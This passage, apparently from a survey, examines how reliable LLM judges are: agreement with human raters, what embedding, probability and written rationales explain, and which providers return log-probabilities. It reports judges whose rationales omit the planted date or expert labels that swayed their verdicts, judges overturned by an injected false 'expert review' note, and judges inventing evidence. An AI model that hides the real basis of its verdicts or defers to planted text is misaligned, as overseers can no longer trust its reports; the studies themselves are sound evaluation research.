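Developers often take agreement between several judges as a sign that their scores are right. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Every figure in the table is an average correlation between two individual raters.

| Quality | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
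| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On task quality, which concerns requirements a rater can verify, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the level people reached with each other. The figure was 58% for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucinations, although the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. The judges' consensus must partly reflect something the human raters did not share, perhaps because the models learned from similar text and feedback.

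Mukherjee and colleagues call both of the qualities with weaker agreement subjective. That is debatable for hallucinations, since people can often check whether an answer contains invented facts. The human raters may have lacked the time or knowledge to check, in which case the LLM judges may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the humans. The study can't rule this out, and it has only one clearly verifiable quality to compare with the other two. The gap in agreement also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

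Adding more judges helped only to a limited extent. The next table shows how well one judge, the average of five judges and one human rater each agree with the mean score of two other people. The researchers reported angles between sets of scores, which the table converts to the equivalent correlations. The column for unlimited judges extrapolates the trend from one to five judges.

| Quality | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person |
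|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few judges, because averaging does not remove the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that no number of these judges would match a person on the two weaker qualities. The remaining difference is small, but comparing the average of several judges with one person favours the judges, because averaging several people would also reduce noise.

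On a second dataset, of medical advice in three Indian languages, the gap between LLM judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people was larger. When the judges chose the better of two answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.445 among themselves and 0.128 with people. There is no comparable figure for agreement between people, because the dataset merges its 15 annotators' labels into a single set, so unreliable human labels might explain some of the gap.

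Wang and colleagues' results on code summaries fit this pattern. Two of the methods that used large models correlated with each other at 0.79, but no prompted judge reached a correlation of even 0.30 with human judges. Checking these methods only against each other would have made their scores look trustworthy.

### Where people agree too little to settle it

Consistency between repeated runs is even weaker evidence than agreement between different models. *Hy-MT3* compares TransRubric with ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric with two open-weight models as judges. This compares ten different people with ten runs of the same two models, which would naturally repeat most of their own mistakes.

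The more useful test in *Hy-MT3* looks at which of two translations each rater preferred. TransRubric agreed with an expert-revised standard on 59.9% of pairs. The ten human annotators averaged 54.7%, and seven of them scored lower than TransRubric. If anything, the test favoured the annotators, because the experts made the standard by revising the annotators' scores. But the annotators, though trained, did little better than a coin toss, and TransRubric still disagreed with the standard on about 40% of pairs.

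Research proposals are even harder to judge, because nobody knows yet which project will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

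With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The original 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the rerun does not establish that newer models are worse at this task. It does give reason to doubt that a stronger model is automatically a better judge. Stronger models were better judges of code translation and at WMT, but in those tasks the source largely determines what a good response must contain. A research proposal has no such source, so being better at checking a text against one may not help.

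## What each approach can and cannot explain

Agreement with people is an average over many responses, but a developer whose response gets a 2 also wants to know why. Wang and colleagues express a common view: embedding-based and probability-based methods do not explain their scores, while output-based methods usually do. Whether this is right depends on what the explanation is for. It can do three separate things:

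- It can locate the fault by pointing to the part of the response that is wrong.
- It can give a reason that a reader can check, for example that the source has 1932 and the response has 1923.
- It can reveal the cause of the score, meaning something that would have led to a different score if it had been different.

A judge's written explanation can identify a real error without giving the actual reason for the score. For example, a judge might give a response a low mark because it is short, then write an explanation that points out a wrong date in the response. A reader could confirm the error and correct it, and the mark might stay the same.

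### A wrong date and a rare word

Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932" and the response is "The viaduct opened in 1923". The bridge is a viaduct, so the date is the only error. The figures in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Response token | Closest reference token | Cosine similarity | Probability given the reference | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
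| The | The | 0.97 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| viaduct | bridge | 0.84 | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| opened | opened | 0.96 | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| in | in | 0.97 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| 1923 | 1932 | 0.93 | 0.004 | −5.52 |

BERTScore's matrix shows which tokens the method matched. A reader who sees 1923 next to 1932 may spot the error, but the method counts the pair as a good match. The wrong year lowers precision by 0.014, while changing "bridge" to "viaduct" lowers it by 0.032. Nothing in the matrix indicates that only the wrong year makes the sentence false.

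The log-probabilities make the date stand out much more, but they do the same to "viaduct". A program that highlights improbable tokens would mark both, and the reader would have to work out which one is wrong.

Measuring each word's probability again without the reference, as FFLM does, could separate unusual wording from factual errors. A reference that mentions a bridge might raise the probability of "viaduct" from 0.0005 to 0.003, while one that gives the date as 1932 might lower the probability of "1923" from 0.01 to 0.004. This drop would not appear if the reference also mentioned 1923.

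Both methods' scores are averages of the numbers in the table, so a developer can calculate exactly how much each token contributed. This is an advantage over a written verdict, but it only partly explains the score. It does not show why the model gave "1923" and "1932" similar vectors, or why it assigned "viaduct" a low probability.

### Two rationales from GPT-4o

A judge that writes a rationale can supply the missing reason. Wang and colleagues print two examples by GPT-4o, one good and one bad.

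In the good example, a model had translated a short C program into Python. The C program generates five pseudo-random numbers from a fixed starting value, or seed, so it prints the same numbers every time. The Python version stores the seed but never uses it, and calls Python's own random-number function instead. GPT-4o explained that this call did not reproduce the seed-based calculation, and gave the translation 3 out of 5. The human score was 3.25. Anyone can check the explanation by running both programs twice. GPT-4o missed a smaller error: the Python version can also produce 1,000,000, one more than the C program's maximum.

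In the bad example, a model was asked to summarise what a piece of code does, but it described the code step by step, including internal names, error logging and a debug mode. People gave this summary 2.75. GPT-4o gave it 5, called it concise and, in its rationale, praised the details that a summary should have left out.

This rationale is still more useful than the score alone. A developer can see that the judge applied the wrong standard and can rewrite the prompt to ask for a statement of purpose only. But the rationale doesn't establish why GPT-4o gave the 5. Those details may have raised the score, or the text's length may have raised it and GPT-4o then listed what the text contained.

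Two chosen examples do not show how often judges find the right fault. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had GPT-4o and two people mark faulty passages in summaries. On one set of texts, the two people's marks overlapped with an F1 of 0.34 by the more lenient of two measures, while GPT-4o's overlap with theirs was 0.19 and 0.26. On another set, GPT-4o's overlap with one annotator (0.27) was about the same as the two people's overlap with each other (0.28). GPT-4o also marked many more passages than either person. Because the two people agreed so little, it is hard to tell how many of the extra marks were mistakes.

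A judge can find the right passage and criticise it for the wrong reason. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgments on AI agents' work, human reviewers therefore checked the location of each reported error separately from the judge's critique of it. They reviewed only records in which a judge had reported an error, so the dataset reveals false alarms better than missed errors.

### Causes that judges do not mention

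Researchers can test whether something caused a verdict by changing only that thing. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with false labels in *The Silent Judge*. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence about each text, such as that it was written in 2025 or in 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

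When comparing answers to questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. The labels changed the verdict for at least 30 of the 100 pairs. Swapping them changed Gemini's rate by 16 percentage points. Labelling an answer as an expert's instead of an unknown source's made a difference of 18 points for GPT-4o.

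Neither judge ever mentioned a label in its rationale. Both justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for dates. "Shift" is the difference in percentage points between the two label orders, and "mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the date.

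| Judge | Answers: shift | Answers: mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned them when comparing answers, but doing so did not make them less biased. The averages don't show whether they mentioned the dates in the same cases where the dates changed their verdict.

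A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. That might justify some of the shift, but a judge that relied on the date for this reason should have mentioned it. The date is less clearly relevant to a story.

A rationale can omit a cue that influenced the verdict and still be accurate in what it says. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint and that, conversely, a model may mention a hint only to reject it. A short rationale cannot list everything that influenced a verdict. Even so, readers could not have learned from GPT-4o's rationales that the date decided almost a third of its verdicts.

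Judges' rationales reveal some biases but not others. *Justice or Prejudice?* found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. A developer could discover that bias by reading the rationales, but they did not reveal the effect of telling a judge that an answer had been refined.

A false label can also change a judge's rationale without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open-weight judges pairs of summaries that a language model had written to have the same content. They labelled one summary in each pair as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program. When the verdict stayed the same, the rationales of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still often leaned towards what the false labels suggested, while those of the other three judges rarely did. The researchers measured this by embedding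 similarity, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### A reason written after the score

The prompt in *The Silent Judge* asked for the chosen response and then the reason. In that order, the probability of the whole reply is:

p(reply) = p(verdict | prompt) × p(rationale | prompt, verdict)

The rationale does not appear in the first term, so it cannot have produced the verdict. It may still be accurate, because the hidden states that led to the verdict are also available when the judge writes the rationale. But the judge would have to write something plausible even if the verdict came from the label. Wang and colleagues note that G-Eval has the same limitation because its judge gives the score first.

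If a judge reasons first, its rationale can influence the verdict, and there is evidence that it often does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before their verdicts. This generally made the judges less consistent on easier questions. On harder questions, weaker judges often became much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Xu describes the verdict of a judge that reasons first as a transcription of a decision it has already made in prose.

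The decision may even be set before the model writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which studied question answering, not judging, predicted models' final answers from their hidden states before the models had written any reasoning. Adjusting those hidden states could change the answer. When the adjustment led a model to a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes contained invented facts or did not support the conclusion. Written reasoning can therefore follow from an earlier decision instead of producing it.

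Reasoning first does not reliably remove the influence of a cue either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) put an earlier score in the judge's prompt, which pulled new scores towards that score. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect for the model and task used to test them.

Tapwal and colleagues tried a stricter procedure. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them. It cannot edit these notes, and it must score the summaries from them alone before ranking them. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, ordinary judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% under the stricter procedure.

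Part of this improvement comes from ties. The stricter judges declared a tie for 82% to 94% of pairs, while the ordinary judges declared almost none. A tie is the correct verdict for summaries with the same content, but the result does not show how well the procedure detects real differences. Simply telling judges to consider the criteria helped little and made them more susceptible to padding and a confident tone. The printed prompt for that version still put the verdict before the explanation, so it may not have properly tested the effect of reasoning first.

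A judge with better evidence can still reach a verdict that contradicts what it found. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check an AI agent's work. They added a false note to the prompt saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's own. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but still failed the agent.

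The two Claude models typically erred by investigating, stating the right conclusion and then deferring to the note. This happened in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, as classified by a panel of three models that included Opus 4.7. A careful reader could catch such a mistake, because the findings contradict the verdict. The two smaller open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon, which is harder to notice from the rationale.

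Adding a line that told Sonnet not to trust earlier reviews reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of Sonnet's wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

### Whether rationales help people catch errors

A rationale that does not reveal the cause of a verdict could still be useful if it helped people notice when the judge was wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations often persuaded people who had disagreed with it, but this does not show whether the explanations help people notice errors, because a wrong explanation can also persuade.

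*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The judge searched the web to check sentences written by Gemini, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and rated each sentence as accurate or not. It was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the judge was least confident, people were more accurate. The researchers therefore showed different parts of the judge's output to different groups of people and compared the groups' accuracy on these sentences.

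People who saw the reasoning and ratings along with the evidence were right 86% of the time when the judge was right, but they did significantly worse than people without help when the judge was wrong. Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the judge was right and did not lower it when the judge was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

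Even this benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, and the quotations no longer helped them on the difficult ones. Showing them the full output with ratings and confidence made them less accurate.

Other studies test explanations of answers, not of verdicts. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

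Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance. Justifications helped language models that had to check the answers without reasoning, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. The students could already solve many of the problems, so they had less to gain from the justifications.

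Training a model to write answers that people prefer may make its errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers by Tulu 3.1 8B that language-model raters had accepted without seeing a justification. Seeing the justification led the raters to reject 71.7% of such answers before the model's preference training and 60.2% after it.

Explanations clearly helped people in one study. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, an admission test for US law schools. Those who saw an AI's prediction with its explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction. They also recovered from the AI's wrong predictions more often, though still less than half the time. The explanations may have worked better there because LSAT questions contain all the information needed to check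 an argument. This suggests asking a judge to quote the source when it gives its reason, so that the reader can check the verdict.

### Why a rating and a yes-or-no answer can conflict

Researchers can look inside an open-weight judge for the cause of a verdict. A probe shows what information an observer can decode from the hidden states, but not whether the judge used that information. Feldhus and colleagues go beyond probing by changing parts of the computation to see how the verdict changes.

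They wanted to explain conflicts such as one by Gemma 3 12B. When they asked it to rate the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake, it gave 3 out of 5. When they asked whether the same descriptions were similar, it answered "No". They studied five open-weight models on five tasks, including grammar, sentence similarity and preferences between responses. The method has four steps:

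1. The researchers write pairs of prompts of equal length, one with a text that deserves a high rating and one with a text that deserves a low rating.
2. They run the model on both and estimate how much each connection between its components contributes to the difference in expected score. The estimate multiplies the change in the signal from the sending component by the sensitivity of the expected score to that signal.
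3. They keep the most important connections and check them. Starting from the low-rated run, they restore only these connections to their values in the high-rated run. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference.
4. They repeat the process for the same texts with a yes-or-no question or another choice of labels. Components that matter for both formats form a shared evaluating part, and those that matter for only one are formatting parts.

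In Gemma 3 12B, for example, the grammar task involved 17 attention heads. Three belonged to the shared part, nine only to the rating format and five only to the yes-or-no format. The formatting parts were mostly in the last layers.

This division would explain the conflict over the boy and the lake. Suppose the shared part represents the similarity of the descriptions as 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating part might turn any value from 0.4 to 0.6 into a 3, while the yes-or-no part might need at least 0.7 for a "Yes". The model would then give a 3 and a "No" from the same evaluation. Its explanation for either answer would probably discuss the descriptions, even though the answers differed because of the format.

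To test whether the shared part is responsible for the models' ratings, the researchers removed it by setting its output to zero. The ratings collapsed on every task tested. Removing any large part of a model could ruin everything it does, so the researchers also asked the models factual questions. In four of the models, removing the shared part almost always damaged factual knowledge less than removing a random set of components of the same size.

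That is a fairly weak standard. Removing the shared part still reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, though removing random components reduced it to 20%. The shared part therefore matters more for judging than for recalling facts, but it is not used only for judging.

Gemma 3 12B was the exception. Removing its shared part reduced accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while removing random components reduced it to 56%. Removing only the three shared attention heads reduced accuracy to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. In this model, judging and factual knowledge depend on some of the same components, so the division between the two is less clear. It also gave the conflicting answers about the boy and the lake.

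A further test copied the shared part's activity from a run in which the model rated a text 5 out of 5 into a run in which it would normally answer "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. In the other four models, it did so in only 5% to 41% of cases on the preference task.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the formatting parts, which may not work with a signal from another format, but they acknowledge that the shared part's activity may instead differ between formats. Their account is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5-7B and more tentative for the rest. It also explains a general pattern rather than individual scores, so a developer who wants to know why one summary got a 3 would learn which components mattered but not which sentence to fix.

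### Whether only written verdicts explain themselves

The table also covers score-token probabilities, which do not show what the judge objected to.

| Approach | Locates the fault | Gives a checkable reason | Reveals the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-based | Partly, but also marks harmless rewording | No | Gives each token's share of the score, but not why the vectors are similar |
| Probability-based | Partly, but also marks rare correct words | No | Gives each token's share of the score, but not why a token is improbable |
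| Output-based, with a rationale | Often, but can miss or invent faults | Yes, though the reason may be wrong | Not reliably |
| Score-token probabilities | No | No | Shows only how close the judge was to another mark |
| Hidden states | Not in the studies above | No | Partly, if researchers change them and observe the verdict |

Only output-based methods can give reasons for their scores, such as that a summary should have stated what the code is for. Embedding and probability-based methods can still help explain a score by directing a reader to suspicious words. They also tend to be better at showing what caused a score. The arithmetic behind a BERTScore can be inspected, while an LLM judge can write a fluent rationale that leaves out what decided its verdict.

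An output-based method also gives a reason only if the judge writes one. A bare mark explains less than BERTScore's matrix does.

A developer who suspects that a particular detail lowered a response's score can test this with any of these approaches by changing only that detail and scoring the response again. If correcting a date from 1923 to 1932 raises the score but replacing "viaduct" with "bridge" does not, the low score was due to the date rather than the unusual word. A prompted judge may give the same text different scores, so the developer should repeat each request several times.

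## What closed models rule out

Changing one detail and scoring the response again requires only a score, and any judge that answers a prompt can give one. Many of the other methods need numbers that the provider of a closed model may withhold. (A closed model is one that people can use only through its provider's interface.)

Embedding-based and probability-based methods need embeddings or token probabilities from the judge, but they need only text from the model that wrote the response. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods are impractical for judging code, partly because the interfaces of many leading models return only text. This is a reason not to use those models as judges with these methods, but any open-weight model can still score their output. For example, UniXcoder, the open encoder that Wang and colleagues used for BERTScore, could compare a program by GPT-4o with a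 reference as easily as it compared the programs in their study.

The two roles need the same access only when a model judges its own work, as in Gulati and Wunder's tests on mathematics problems.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the judge must provide | Possible if the judge returns only text? |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, MoverScore | A vector for every token | No |
| Similarity of whole texts | One vector for each text | No, but a separate embedding service can provide it |
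| BARTScore, GPTScore, FFLM, DeltaScore | The probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies | No |
| Expected score, probability of "yes" | The probabilities of the possible verdicts | Only as an estimate from repeated replies |
| Probes, LAGER | Hidden states and, for LAGER, the output matrix | No |
| Human-Residual Steering | Hidden states and a way to change them | No |
| Written marks and comparisons | The reply | Yes |

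### Probabilities of text the judge did not write

BARTScore and its relatives need prompt-token probabilities, which the model assigns to the text the evaluator sends, because that text includes the response being judged. An expected score is computed from the verdict in the model's reply, so it needs only the probabilities of the generated tokens.

A decoder can compute probabilities for both the text it is given and the text it generates, but its provider may return only those for the generated text. Suppose an evaluator wants the probability of "The viaduct opened in 1923" given a reference. If the evaluator sends both texts to a chat model, the model might reply "The second sentence has the wrong year". The interface could then return the probabilities of the words in that reply, but not the probability of "1923" in the sentence being evaluated.

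Because of this restriction, Wang and colleagues tested GPTScore and FFLM with the older davinci-002, which still returned prompt-token probabilities, although neither method requires an older model. OpenAI offered davinci-002 through its Completions interface, which it had labelled "legacy" and for which it planned no new public models.

There are several apparent ways around the restriction, but none works well:

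- The evaluator could ask the model to copy out the response and use the probabilities of the copy. But a model that has just read a text can predict nearly every token of a copy, so good and bad responses would both score close to zero.
- The evaluator could request many replies and count how often the response appears. If a response has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, it would appear about once in a million replies.
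- If the interface can continue an unfinished text, the evaluator could send the response one token at a time and look for the real next token among the likeliest alternatives. A response of 100 tokens would need 100 requests, and the interface might list only 20 alternatives each time.

The last method loses the tokens that matter most. If the twentieth alternative has a probability of 0.002, a missing token's probability could be 0.002 or 0.00001. In a response of 20 tokens, that difference changes the mean log-probability by about 0.26, more than many real errors do.

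### What providers return

For a few years, access to the probabilities of generated tokens improved. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes chat models that return the log-probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives. A request to GPT-4.1 nano in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows that the limit later rose to 20. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced similar access to Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

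OpenAI and Google have since removed this access from newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Sol supports log-probabilities. Some earlier OpenAI models gave partial access. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but not of any alternatives. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when they also requested a fixed JSON format.

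An expected score depends on the probability of every mark, including those the judge did not choose. If a judge chooses "4" with a probability of 0.6 and the interface returns no other probabilities, the remaining 0.4 could be divided among the other marks in any way. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected score could be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.4. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of the chosen token is nearly enough, provided that the judge gives almost no probability to words other than "yes" and "no".

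Google stopped returning log-probabilities from models already in use. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer returned log-probabilities. The reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026.

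Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and ignores most unsupported settings without an error message. An evaluator who moves a scoring program from one provider to another should therefore check that the responses contain log-probabilities. This check is also useful with OpenAI's models, because a reply in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* explains that the field can be empty even when a developer requests it.

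The table summarises access to recent judges. The limit on alternatives for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from the documentation of LangChain, a programming library. That documentation also covers log-probabilities from Fireworks and Together, two companies that run open-weight models for customers.

| Judge | Generated-token probabilities | Alternatives per token | Prompt-token probabilities | Date of evidence |
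|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | None | No | 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chosen token only | None | No | Spring 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, with reasoning off | At least the likeliest token | No | January 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Up to 20 | No | 2025; model still available on 18 November 2026 |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-style interface | No | None | No | October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.x | No | None | No | August 2026 |
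| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Up to 20 | No | August 2026; limit from undated documentation |
| Open-weight model on Fireworks or Together | Yes | The evaluator sets the number | Depends on the host | Undated documentation |
| Open-weight model that the evaluator runs | Yes | Whole vocabulary | Yes | Does not depend on a provider |

Seeing only the 20 most likely tokens does little harm when the judge just has to answer "yes" or "no". Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores from those 20 tokens, giving a response 0.5 if neither answer was among them. This changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001 in every test, and at most 7 of 4,883 responses needed the 0.5. The limit is a problem for scoring supplied text, because an error in the text may be an improbable token, while a "yes" or "no" verdict is usually among the most likely.

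### Embedding services

Some providers sell access to embedding models. Gao and colleagues give the example of Ragas, which compares questions using vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. This works with a closed model because Ragas needs only one vector for each question.

BERTScore requires an embedding vector for each token, so a service that returns only one vector for a whole text is not enough. Comparing a two-token response with a three-token reference takes six similarities, and nobody can recover them from the single similarity between two whole-text vectors. For instance, if a service averages its token vectors, a text with token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets the same vector, (0.5, 0.5), as a text whose two tokens both have the vector (0.5, 0.5).

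Sending each word to the service separately would produce a vector for every word, but the vectors wouldn't reflect the words' context. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so every word would have a perfect match and the similarity would be 1. Matching whole sentences is a better compromise for long responses. The service returns a vector for each sentence, and the evaluator finds the closest reference sentence for each one. This keeps the context within a sentence, but it can't show which word differs.

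An embedding service also does not give access to the hidden states a closed chat model computes when it judges a text. A classifier trained on the service's vectors could predict human ratings, but it would learn from a general representation of the text, not from those hidden states.

Comparing embeddings rarely requires a closed service. In the French transcript tests, embeddings from Sentence-CamemBERT-Large, a fairly small open encoder, matched people's judgments as often as those from any of the much larger models.

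### Why providers withhold these numbers

Providers that withhold token probabilities probably do so because the probabilities make a model easier to copy. A competitor can train a new model on a closed model's replies, but each token in a reply shows only the option that was chosen. The probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were, so the competitor learns more from every request.

Complete sets of logits reveal part of the model. GPT-2, for example, computes its 50,257 logits from a hidden state of 768 numbers. The logits would therefore vary in at most 768 independent directions, however many prompts someone tried. Finding those directions would reveal the size of the hidden state and much about the output matrix. Providers make this harder by returning 20 alternatives instead of the whole vocabulary, and harder still by returning none.

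Providers also have ordinary reasons to drop a feature that few customers use. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer noticed that Google's newer interface had no setting for log-probabilities, and someone replied that Google had streamlined the interface. With reasoning models, providers may have less reason to keep the feature, since the score a model gives after written reasoning often has a probability close to 1.

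### What a written verdict loses

Gulati and Wunder's results can be used to estimate how much worse judges perform without this access. They used open-weight judges, so they could compare a written "yes" or "no" with the probability of "yes" and with a probe on the hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong solutions, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Problems | Written verdict | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
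|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

In every row, using the probability instead of the written verdict improves results more than adding the hidden states does, though the two gains are almost equal for Llama on MATH. The probe also had the advantage of thousands of labelled solutions. For judges like these, losing access to verdict probabilities therefore matters more than losing access to hidden states alone.

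A yes-or-no verdict exaggerates the loss because it sorts the solutions into two groups. A written mark from 1 to 10 would distinguish more of them. The judges were also small, and a stronger closed model's written verdicts may be better than these judges' probabilities.

### Asking the same judge several times

An evaluator can partly make up for missing verdict probabilities by asking the judge repeatedly and averaging its scores, as G-Eval does. The standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so halving the error takes four times as many replies. The next table shows how often the averages would correctly order the two responses from the earlier example, which have expected scores of 4.2 and 3.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.6.

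| Replies per response | Standard error of each average | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested how much averaging improves agreement with people. It used BIGGEN-Bench, a set of nine kinds of task with hand-written scoring criteria, and measured agreement as the correlation with human scores. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, saw the criteria and a reference answer, wrote feedback and gave a mark from 1 to 5. The study compared the mark from a single reply generated by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, with three ways of combining five sampled marks.

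| Judge | Greedy decoding | Most common mark | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The mean did best for both judges, even with the criteria, the reference or both removed. This is probably because it keeps information that the most common mark and the median discard. If a judge gives marks of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the most common mark and the median are both 4, while the mean is 4.4.

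Most of this improvement is what the removal of random variation would produce. If two sampled marks for the same response correlate at *ρ*, averaging *k* of them should multiply the correlation with human scores by:

√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

Yamauchi and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.908 among GPT-4o's five marks and 0.806 among Llama's. With these values as *ρ*, and greedy decoding treated as an ordinary single sample, the formula predicts correlations of about 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.645 for Llama, close to the actual 0.666 and 0.641. It also predicts that any number of further samples would add less than 0.01 for GPT-4o and about 0.015 for Llama. Five replies are therefore enough for many evaluations, although separating two nearly equal responses may take 20.

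Averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. In the same study, the prompt made more difference than averaging. Removing the criteria and the reference from the prompt lowered the correlation of the averaged marks from 0.666 to 0.487 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.346 for Llama. Describing only the marks 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, so the criteria can be short.

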